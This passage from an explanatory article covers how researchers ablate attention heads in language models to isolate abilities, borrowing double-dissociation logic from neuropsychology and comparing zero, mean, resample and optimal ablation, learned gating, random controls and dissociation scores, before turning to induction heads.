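# Removing attention heads from language models to isolate specific abilities

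## Attention heads, damage and dissociation

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. A model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers study them by ablation, which means switching some off and testing which abilities the model has lost. Removing a few heads can severely impair one ability, such as copying a random string, while leaving other abilities almost unchanged.

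The reasoning behind removing attention heads comes from the study of brain injury. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares its indirect way of studying a large model to that of a neuroscientist who, among other things, examines patients with damage to one part of the brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which removes single neurons rather than heads, justifies its method by citing patients who lose most of their language but keep their formal reasoning. Psychologists have argued for decades over what such losses prove, and most of their worries apply to language models too.

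### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention block and a feed-forward network. The attention block contains the heads and carries information between positions in the text. The feed-forward network works on each position separately.

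Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers added. Each addition stays there unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary.

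A head performs two operations. It first chooses where to read. At the current position it computes a vector, the query, and at every position up to and including the current one it computes another, the key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position receives. Then comes the writing: the head extracts some information from each position, takes the weighted sum and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of head *h* in layer *l* at position *i* is

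$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^{l,h}_{i,j}\; x^{l-1}_j\, W^{l,h}_V W^{l,h}_O$$

and the weights come from

$$a^{l,h}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x^{l-1}_i W^{l,h}_Q \,(X^{l-1}_{\le i} W^{l,h}_K)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x^{l-1}_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* after the previous layer, $X^{l-1}_{\le i}$ stacks those vectors for all positions up to *i*, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. Training sets the four matrices *W*. The softmax function turns raw matching scores into positive weights that add up to one, and it exaggerates differences. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the head reads almost entirely from one position.

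The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the query-key circuit, which determines where the head reads, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the output-value circuit, which determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two circuits are separable. Two heads can attend to the same earlier word, with one passing on its exact spelling and the other its meaning, so a head's attention pattern is not enough to tell what it contributes.

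They also point out that the heads in one layer work in parallel and that their outputs are added together. This makes removal easy, because a researcher can alter one term of the sum, or block what a head reads, without changing the other heads in that layer. Later layers are affected, however, because they read a changed residual stream. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines the loss of the head's own contribution with the changes this loss causes in later layers.

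Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, according to *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025), for a total of 1,024. Removing 20 heads takes away about 2% of them. Each layer divides 4,096 numbers among its 32 heads, so each head gets 128, which limits how much information it can carry. Going by the model descriptions in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 and Llama-3-70B has 5,120.

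### Two sources for an answer

Suppose a long prompt contains the sentence "The spare key is in the blue tin" and ends by asking where the spare key is. The model could not have learned the answer in training, so it has to find it in the prompt, which is called in-context retrieval. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes a common test of this ability, the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the experimenter hides one short sentence in a long document and asks the model for the information in it.

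If the prompt is only the question "What is the capital of France?", a correct answer has to come from what training stored in the model's weights. This is called parametric recall. Researchers often distinguish it from finding an answer in the prompt, though they use various names for the two. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, sort heads into four stages of processing, including "knowledge recalling" and "in-context identification". *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) divides its test tasks along a similar line. A prompt can also contradict a stored fact, and *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used such conflicts to look for heads that favour either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt.

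Removing attention heads can damage both retrieval and recall. Retrieval depends on heads because they move information between positions. Ferrando and colleagues report an account of the feed-forward network as a kind of memory, with stored patterns and stored responses to them, but recall still needs some information to move between positions. In the question about France, the word "France" comes before the position where the answer must appear, so a head has to carry information forward from it. Experiments are needed to determine which ability suffers more.

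### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation is damage that impairs ability A much more than ability B. The memory patient Henry Molaison, known as HM, is an example. To treat seizures that other treatments had not controlled, surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including the hippocampal formation. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* recounts that he kept no memory of daily events afterwards. He could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. Yet he could briefly hold a list of digits in mind and repeat it, six digits forwards and five backwards. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) cites this as evidence that his short-term memory was intact.

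The evidence did not yet require short-term and long-term memory to be separate systems. The dominant model of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more. HM could have lost only that additional part. The model could not explain a patient with impaired short-term memory but intact long-term memory.

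Such a patient, KF, soon turned up. A severe head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, but he learned pairs of words, a test of long-term memory, at a normal rate. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that his short-term memory was impaired and his long-term memory intact, her colleague Tim Shallice told her that this was "theoretically impossible". HM and KF together form a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs ability A more than B and another impairs B more than A. According to Davies, the two cases shifted support towards models in which information reaches long-term memory by a separate route.

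The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, when discussing temporal lobe injuries that impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. He warned that this pattern might only mean that the visual task was more vulnerable than the tactile one. Better evidence would come from a second injury, elsewhere in the brain, with the reverse effect. Later cognitive neuropsychologists dropped the requirement that the two injuries be in different places, because they were studying how the mind is organised rather than where its functions are located in the brain. The requirement applies again in experiments on attention heads, because the experimenter chooses which heads to remove and knows exactly where they are.

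### When one task is simply harder

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) explains the main weakness of a single dissociation with the example of people who can walk perfectly well but can hardly run. Nobody concludes from this that walking and running depend on different organs. Running fails first because it needs more from the same legs and lungs. In a 1988 book, Shallice gave the similar example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, and called this kind of pattern a resource artefact. His *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (1991) names differences in the resources that tasks need as one of several artefacts that can mislead a researcher.

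Suppose a model has a single mechanism for copying words from earlier in the prompt, and it copies each word correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model's accuracy is *p* on a test that asks for one word, and $p^{50}$ on a test that asks for a list of fifty words with no mistakes.

| State of the model | *p* | One word correct | Fifty words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 99% | 61% |
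| Light damage | 0.95 | 95% | 8% |
| Heavy damage | 0.30 | 30% | 0% |

Light damage lowers the imaginary model's score by 4 points on the short test and 53 points on the long one. The model has only one copying mechanism, which the damage makes slightly less reliable. The resulting small errors compound on the long test, while the short-test score stays close to its ceiling. An experimenter who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the model has heads specifically for copying long lists.

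In the last row, heavy damage lowers the short-test score by 69 points but the long-test score by only 61, because the long-test score started only 61 points above the floor. Measured in points lost, light damage affects the long test more and heavy damage affects the short test more, so two doses of the same damage look like a double dissociation.

Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, describe two hypothetical patients with damage to the same capacity. One has lost 25% of it and the other 70%. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On a second task, it hardly changes until about 30% of the capacity is gone, then drops steeply. The patient with the 25% loss therefore does better on the second task than on the first, while the other patient shows the opposite pattern. A researcher who did not know how performance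 on each task changes with the loss could easily infer that the tasks depend on two separate systems.

### Why the reverse loss matters

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the two lesions on the same task, as well as the two tasks under the same lesion. In the table above, the model does worse on both tests after heavy damage than after light damage. If two lesions damage the same shared resource to different degrees, the heavier one must impair performance on each test at least as much as the lighter one.

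In another invented example, lesion 1 leaves list copying at 10% and the recall of capital cities at 80%, while lesion 2 leaves them at 55% and 25%. Suppose that both tasks draw on a single resource and that having less of it never improves either task. The copying scores then imply that lesion 2 left more of the resource intact, and the recall scores imply that lesion 1 did. Both cannot be true, so the assumption of a single resource must be false. The argument requires no other assumptions about the tasks. One may be far harder than the other, and the curves relating their scores to the resource may otherwise have any shape, including flat stretches at the floor and the ceiling.

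For a double dissociation, Davies, following Shallice, requires that patient A do significantly better than patient B on task I, and that patient B do significantly better than patient A on task II. He shows that this matters more than the older requirement that each patient be entirely normal on the spared task, because two patients can meet the older requirement and still differ only in how much of one system they have lost. In experiments on language models, the "spared" ability usually drops a little too, but a small drop is tolerable if each damaged model still does significantly better than the other on its spared task.

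Chater and Ganis again use the human body as an example. Some people can walk but not run, but presumably nobody can run but not walk. With running and throwing, a person can lose either ability and keep the other, since a broken leg prevents running and a broken arm prevents throwing.

One of the argument's assumptions, that damage never improves performance, may not hold for language models. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads delete information that other components have written, so removing such a head might raise a score. Even if every assumption holds, a crossed result rules out only the explanation that both tasks depend on one shared resource. Two mechanisms that each serve both tasks, in different proportions, could produce it, and so could some networks without separate modules. Davies therefore treats double dissociation as evidence that favours one theory over its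 rivals, not as proof.

### What a convincing double dissociation needs

Unlike a neurologist studying brain damage, an experimenter with a language model can choose exactly which attention heads to remove, restore them, and make a second lesion in the same network. It is therefore fair to expect stronger evidence from these experiments than a comparison of two patients could provide.

1. Two distinct lesions. The two sets of heads should have few members in common. If the sets contain $|L_1|$ and $|L_2|$ heads and the model has *N*, then random choice alone would lead them to share $|L_1||L_2|/N$ heads on average, the yardstick that *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies. For two sets of 50 heads in Llama-2-7B that comes to about 2.4. The lesions should also do a comparable amount of harm overall. In one pair from that study, a lesion of a single head lies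 inside another of 578 heads, and a contrast between two such lesions may reflect little more than their size. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) controls for severity by measuring how far each ablation shifts the model's probabilities for the next token.

2. Two tasks with room to fall. The intact model should score well above chance on both, or there is nothing to lose. Scores close to 100% cause trouble too, since a good deal of damage can go unnoticed before the first errors appear. A graded measure, such as the margin by which the model prefers the right answer, picks up harm that a count of right and wrong answers misses. It does not solve everything. *Reading Without a Reader* used graded scores for comprehension and production and still had to withdraw two of its summary statistics, one because its value depended on the scale of the scores and the other because a term common to both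 scores explained it.

3. A crossed result. Each lesion should leave the model better off than the other lesion does on one of the two tasks, by a margin larger than the noise in the measurements. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a study of small recurrent networks, asks that one ablation selectively impair one task and a second ablation the other. Two doses of the same damage can satisfy that wording, as the copying example showed, so the comparison across lesions has to come on top of it.

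4. Random controls. Teuber suspected that any large brain lesion has two effects, a specific one that depends on its place and a general one that perhaps depends on its size. To estimate the general effect in a model, experimenters remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, ideally from the same layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did something close to this with Pythia-14M, a very small model, while studying how it settles the meaning of ambiguous words. The experiment compared the removal of the suspected heads in layer 3 with the removal of other layer-3 heads, whose attention to the helpful words had not grown as the model improved. Only a loss well beyond the control's counts as evidence about the chosen heads.

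5. Replication on new material and in other models. Experimenters usually pick heads because they matter on some set of prompts, and removing them will tend to hurt performance on those same prompts whatever the heads do in general. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* avoids this by selecting neurons on one task and measuring the damage on a different one. As for other models, neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people share the same mental architecture, and this allows them to combine HM and KF in one argument. Nobody can take that for granted with networks that differ in size, training data and random starting point. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* trained its networks for one task from ten random starting points. Repeating the training of a large language model ten times is rarely affordable, so the practical substitute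 is to run the same pair of lesions in several model families.

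## How a head is removed and the damage measured

Most ablation studies follow the same procedure. The experimenter scores every head, removes the *k* highest-scoring ones, tests the damaged model on a target task and on control tasks that the removal should not affect, and then repeats the tests with random heads removed instead. Each step involves choices, several of which can change the result.

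### One study from start to finish

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied these steps to GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The target task was copying. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts, used half to choose heads and kept the other half for testing.

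Huang scored each head by switching off only that head and measuring how far the log-probability of the right word fell. He chose the five heads with the largest falls as candidates. On the fresh prompts, switching off one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which reduced the right word's probability to about two thirds of its former value. The average fall across 1,000 random sets of five heads was 0.029, and no set had an average fall as large as the candidates'.

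These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Huang's control task was adding two small numbers. The candidates' effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but about 8% of the random sets showed a gap at least that large. In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched it. So the result for GPT-2 small is not even a reliable single dissociation. With DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the same procedure gave a gap of 0.492, which no random set reached.

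### Scoring and ranking the heads

Some scores describe what a head does in the intact model, such as how much it attends to the relevant words. These scores take little compute. However, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, stresses that a head's attention pattern is only correlational evidence. Researchers still have to remove the head to test whether the model uses it.

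Other scores, like Huang's, measure damage directly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this approach to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed one head at a time in BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, and found that most contributed little. The method takes one full evaluation per head, and it can miss heads that duplicate each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe an imaginary circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Disabling only one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant.

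A greedy search deals with part of this problem. It removes the head whose removal does the most damage, scores the remaining heads again in the damaged model, and repeats. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,120 evaluations to find five heads this way in a model with 1,024. Removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 55 points. A single round of scoring took 1,024 evaluations, and removing its top five heads lowered accuracy by 48 points.

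Their own method, compressed sensing, reached the same 48 points with only 100 evaluations. It removes many different random subsets of heads and fits the resulting task scores with

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \epsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the model's accuracy in run *i*, $\beta_0$ is its accuracy with no heads missing, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head *j* was missing in that run and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head *j*. A penalty on the size of the effects pushes most of them to zero. The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Heads that duplicate each other break the second assumption, since removing both does more harm than the sum of the two single removals.

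Ranking heads by their effect on the target task alone also selects heads that many tasks depend on. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and filter them out. Removing a single one from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on programming and 38 on general tests. The damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over. An experimenter who had tested only maths might have concluded that the head was specific to maths.

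The last choice is how many heads to remove. Bair and colleagues chose five because removing more added little damage, and two of their maths heads already accounted for a loss of 35 points. Plotting the damage against the number of heads removed is more informative than measuring it at a single number. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes heads cumulatively, in steps from one head up to the whole model, and compares each ranking with five random orderings. All the curves must meet when no heads remain, which gives a simple check on the code.

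### What replaces the head's output

Code meant to remove one head can easily zero the wrong numbers. Software for GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and multiplies them by one large matrix, which contains the output matrices $W_O$ of all the heads. Each head has its own block of numbers before this multiplication, but afterwards every number mixes contributions from all the heads. Huang found existing code that zeroed a block after the multiplication, and compared it with the correct version on the copying task. The two sets of head scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

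After choosing the right place to intervene, the experimenter must still decide what value to put there. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 12 if the text contains a repeated name and 8 if it does not, and half of all texts contain a repeated name. The current text contains one, so the intact head outputs 12.

| Method | Value in place of 12 | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | A value this head never produces |
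| Mean ablation | 10 | The head's usual level, with nothing about this text |
| Resample ablation | 8 or 12, at random | A familiar value, but from another text |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least harm | Nothing about this text, and as little disturbance as possible |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, expresses the difference between zero and mean ablation by writing a head's output on text *x* as $a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$, where $\mu_h$ is the head's average over a reference set of texts and $\delta_h(x)$ is the deviation from that average on *x*. In the example, these are 10 and +2. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. During training, the later layers adapted to always receiving roughly 10 from this head, so a sudden 0 can disrupt computations unrelated to repeated names. Heimersheim and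 Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a head.

The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the method deletes information that varies across the set and preserves information that is constant. If every reference text is an English sentence to translate into French, the average still contains any information in the head's output that identifies the task as translation. Removing that information requires a reference set with many different tasks.

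Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text, drawn at random, and repeats this with many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains how this differs from mean ablation. Mean ablation averages the outputs first and measures the effect of inserting that average, whereas resampling measures the effect of each replacement and then averages the effects. The two methods can give different answers because later layers are not linear. Mean ablation here would insert 10, the average of 8 and 12, which this head never writes. Resampling uses only real outputs, but an 8 gives the model false information that the text has no repeated name.

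Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a more controlled version, which takes the replacement from a prompt that differs in one respect. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", they would insert outputs from "The Louvre is in". Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays the same. This works well for short, fixed sentences but is much harder to arrange for a long document or a maths problem.

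Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of what the head knew about the text. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which may give later layers false information or a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows how much the model needed the head. Their optimal ablation therefore replaces the output with the constant

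$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}(M(x, a),\, M(x))\,\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the current text can do less harm on average. A random replacement does the average harm of many constants, and an average is never below its lowest member.

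### Blocking what a head reads

An experimenter can also stop a head from reading certain positions, rather than change its output directly. Kadir and Sonntag do this by subtracting 10,000 from the head's matching scores for those positions before the softmax, which brings their weights to practically zero. The remaining positions then share all of the head's attention. If the head with scores of 4, 1 and 1 can no longer read from the first position, it reads 50% from each of the other two. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it uses information from different positions, so later layers can receive misleading information as well as too little.

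Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead replace the head's query with its average over 50 sample prompts and leave the keys and values unchanged. The query no longer depends on the question, so the head outputs a blend of information from the whole text. They describe the resulting attention as approximately uniform. This may not hold exactly, because a fixed query can still match some keys better than others. In their software notes, they mention setting the query to zero, which would make every matching score equal and the attention exactly uniform.

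After any of these removals, later layers may make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

### When the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They measured the damage from removing each head and each feed-forward block. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Compared with optimal ablation, zero ablation therefore overstates the importance of a typical component about ninefold, and mean ablation about threefold.

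The ablation method also changed the order of the components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a controlled replacement, in which only the names in the sentence differ. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A study that picks its top heads by zero ablation may therefore remove a different set from one that uses another method.

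Zero ablation and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks the residual stream down into thousands of simpler features) isolated a feature that becomes active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zero ablation of one head in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. These figures come from a single run, but with a gap this large, the choice of ablation method determines whether the head appears to drive the feature.

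The fault may lie with mean ablation rather than zero ablation, because the mean was taken over the test prompts themselves, all of which contained a repeated token. If the head contributes to the feature in every such prompt, its average output includes that contribution, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Averaging over ordinary text would have been a fairer test. For a different feature and a different head in the same layer, both methods gave a drop of about 30%.

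*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation rather than mean ablation because the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often failed to separate one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the head's whole output, including the constant part. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses mean ablation and reports that its findings also held under other methods. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, notes that researchers often don't state the replacement value, the reference set or the measure of performance. A selective loss that appears under both zero and mean ablation is much better evidence than one that appears under only one.

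### Learned gates

The methods so far remove heads completely and usually begin with an idea of what the heads do. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, need no such idea, only a set of texts that represents the task. They multiply the output of every head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates together by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

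$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first term rewards gates that help the model predict the right answer *y* to prompt *x*. The second term pushes every gate slightly up if $\lambda$ is positive and slightly down if it is negative. Here $\sigma^{-1}$ is a bounded function that increases with the gate.

Without a push, a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The task may need the head, or the head may make no difference and the gate may have stayed open. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with an upward push, giving $G^+$, and once with a downward push, giving $G^-$. The values below are invented.

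| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Role | Score for that role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | Facilitating | $G^-$ = 0.95 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | Interfering | $1-G^+$ = 0.95 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | Irrelevant | $G^+(1-G^-)$ = 0.93 |

Head A's gate stays open even under pressure to close, so the head facilitates the task. Head B's gate stays closed under pressure to open, which suggests that the head interferes with the task. Head C's gate moves whichever way it is pushed, so the head is irrelevant. As a check, Nam and colleagues opened and closed gates one after another. Closing facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, closing interfering heads made them more likely, and closing irrelevant heads had almost no effect.

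Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. About 26% of heads facilitated a set of syntax tasks, and 53% facilitated maths. However, the heads' roles varied with the random seed. Across ten fits of Llama-3.1-8B with different seeds, 68.5% of heads facilitated syntax at least once, but only 1.4% did so every time. For maths the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A head labelled irrelevant in one fit may therefore still contribute to the task in the intact model. Fully closing a gate is also the same as zero ablation, so it carries the same risk of spoofing.

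To find selective losses directly, a contrastive version of the method fits one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six simple word tasks, such as turning singulars into plurals. They presented each task either through ten examples or through an instruction with a single example, then fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When plurals were the sixth task, the intact model scored 98% on both versions. Gates fitted to destroy the instruction version left accuracy at 92% with the ten examples and 0% with the instruction. Gates fitted to destroy the ten-example version left accuracy at 0% with the ten examples and 21% with the instruction.

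This is a crossed result on a task that was not used in the fitting, although at 21% the spared version survived only weakly. The results were better for English-to-French translation and present-to-past tense conversion, where the spared version stayed largely intact in both directions. But the procedure searched through all possible gate settings for exactly this kind of selectivity. It shows that heads in one model can be divided this way. Finding the same split between two sets of heads that researchers had picked out by their function would be a stronger result.

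### Random heads, new data and tasks that should survive

A random-head control should have the same number of heads in each layer as the target set. All three universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are in its first two layers. A set of 50 heads drawn at random from the whole model has a 14% chance of including at least one of them, which could make the control so damaging that it hides a real effect of the target heads. If the target heads are all in later layers, a matched draw can't include a universal head.

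In Huang's procedure, the control set has as many heads in each layer as the target set, with no target heads and no repeats. Large lesions can leave too few non-target heads for this. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, removed up to 512 heads, and in some late layers more than half of all heads were targets. Its control used the lowest-scoring heads in those layers, which had to include some targets. In a layer where 60% of heads are targets, a fifth of the layer's heads belong to both sets. This overlap makes the two lesions more alike, so the comparison tends to understate the difference between them.

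One random set is not enough for comparison. If *b* of *R* random sets do at least as much damage as the target set, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. The lowest possible estimate is 0.5 with one random set, 0.048 with 20, and 0.001 with 1,000. Results can also vary widely between random sets. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, forced sets of 100 heads in audio models to attend to a chosen speaker. The results for five layer-matched random sets differed by 64 percentage points in one model and by less than 3 in another. Random controls may be steadier when heads are removed rather than redirected, since Kadir and Sonntag's random sets had almost no effect on average when heads were blocked from reading an image.

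Removing random heads also doesn't show whether two types of head overlap. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads and added a control they call exclusion. When removing heads with a high score for one type, they skipped any that ranked in the top 2% for the other. Without this step, damage from removing heads that belong to both types could count as evidence for either.

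Testing on new data can mean new prompts or new tasks. Huang split the prompts of one task in half, while Yin and Steinhardt scored function vector heads on 26 tasks and then tested their removal on 19 others. Using new prompts guards against heads that scored well by chance, but only new tasks can show that the heads serve a general ability.

GPT-2 small got 0% of the sums in Huang's addition task right before Huang removed any heads, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can always fall further. This only partly solves the problem. In a model that cannot add, the log-probability may reflect little more than a general expectation of digits, so a stable value after a head is removed is almost no evidence about arithmetic. Log-probability is more useful for the copying task, because GPT-2 small could already do it with 99.5% accuracy.

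### The dissociation score

Gema and colleagues summarise the selectivity of a lesion in one number, the dissociation score. If $R_0$ is the intact model's score on the target task and $R(k)$ its score after the removal of *k* heads, and $P_0$ and $P(k)$ are the average scores on the control tasks, then

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

Suppose removing 20 heads lowers a model's retrieval score from 0.80 to 0.20 and its average on three control tasks from 0.90 to 0.81. The relative drops are 0.75 and 0.10, and the difference between them, 0.65, is the dissociation score. A score of 1 means the target ability is gone and the controls are unchanged. A score of 0 means equal relative losses, and a negative score means the control scores fell proportionally more. If removing matched random heads lowers the same two scores to 0.76 and 0.88, the dissociation score is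 only about 0.03.

The average can hide a serious loss on one task. If two of the three control tasks stay at 0.90 and the third falls to 0.63, the average is again 0.81 and the dissociation score is still 0.65. Researchers should therefore report the result for each task alongside the average. They may also report the *k* with the highest score, which biases the score upward unless they choose *k* on separate data.

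A high dissociation score can result from a difference in difficulty alone. In the earlier example, the model has a single copying mechanism, yet light damage gives a score of 0.83 if the fifty-word list is the target and the single word is the control.

The dissociation score is most misleading when the intact model scores near chance on the control tasks. Suppose the same lesion lowers retrieval from 0.80 to 0.20 as before, but the control is now a test with four options per question, and the lesion lowers the model's score on it from 0.40 to 0.25. Guessing alone gives 0.25, so the model has lost the control ability entirely. Yet the relative drop on the control is only 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, so the dissociation score is still fairly high, at 0.375.

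Measuring each drop from the intact score down to the chance level *c* corrects this. The control's relative drop becomes

$$\frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0 - c} = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{0.40 - 0.25} = 1$$

For retrieval, the model has to write out the answer, so chance is close to zero and the drop remains 0.75. The corrected dissociation score is −0.25, which means the lesion damaged the control task more than the target task, even though the control had seemed to be spared.

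Gema and colleagues used open questions as controls. Guessing earns almost nothing on these, so this problem has little effect on their scores. It can be serious with multiple-choice tests. Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head from smaller Llama models lowered accuracy to about 25% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. Their measure of general ability averages scores on MMLU, two other tests that mostly have four options, and one with yes-or-no questions, so guessing would earn about 31%.

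The correction is unreliable when the intact model scores close to chance on the control task. Suppose chance is 25% and the model's true accuracy is 40%. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, a third of the 15-point margin above chance, so the corrected drop would vary widely from one sample of questions to the next. If the intact model scores 80%, the margin is 55 points and the same sampling error matters far less.

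## Induction heads and the copying of earlier text

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head makes the model more likely to predict [B]. Researchers can test this with repeated random strings, because nothing the model learned in training helps it predict the particular tokens, so it can only predict the repetition correctly by copying.

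### The induction algorithm

If each word in the text "Mira Voss met Mira" is one token, an induction head should raise the score of "Voss" as the next token. It must read from position 2, where "Voss" appears, but that position initially has no information about the preceding "Mira". A head in an earlier layer has to add that information, so the algorithm needs two heads, as Olsson and colleagues explain.

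1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head reads, at every position, from the position just before it and adds what it finds. Position 2 now holds "Voss" together with the information that "Mira" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at position 4 from the current token, "Mira". Its keys depend on the information from step 1, so the key at position 2 matches best and the head reads mostly from there. This step is called prefix matching.
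3. The head writes "Voss" into the residual stream at position 4, which raises that word's score. This step is called copying.

Any two tokens could take the place of "Mira" and "Voss", including a pair that never occurred in training.

Because the algorithm needs heads in two different layers, an ordinary one-layer model cannot run it, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in such models. They then changed the architecture so that each key was a blend of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

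$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend performs the same function as the previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also became much better at using earlier text.

Removing a previous-token head should therefore disable the induction heads that depend on it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for such connections in the weights alone. The strength of the connection between two heads is

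$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

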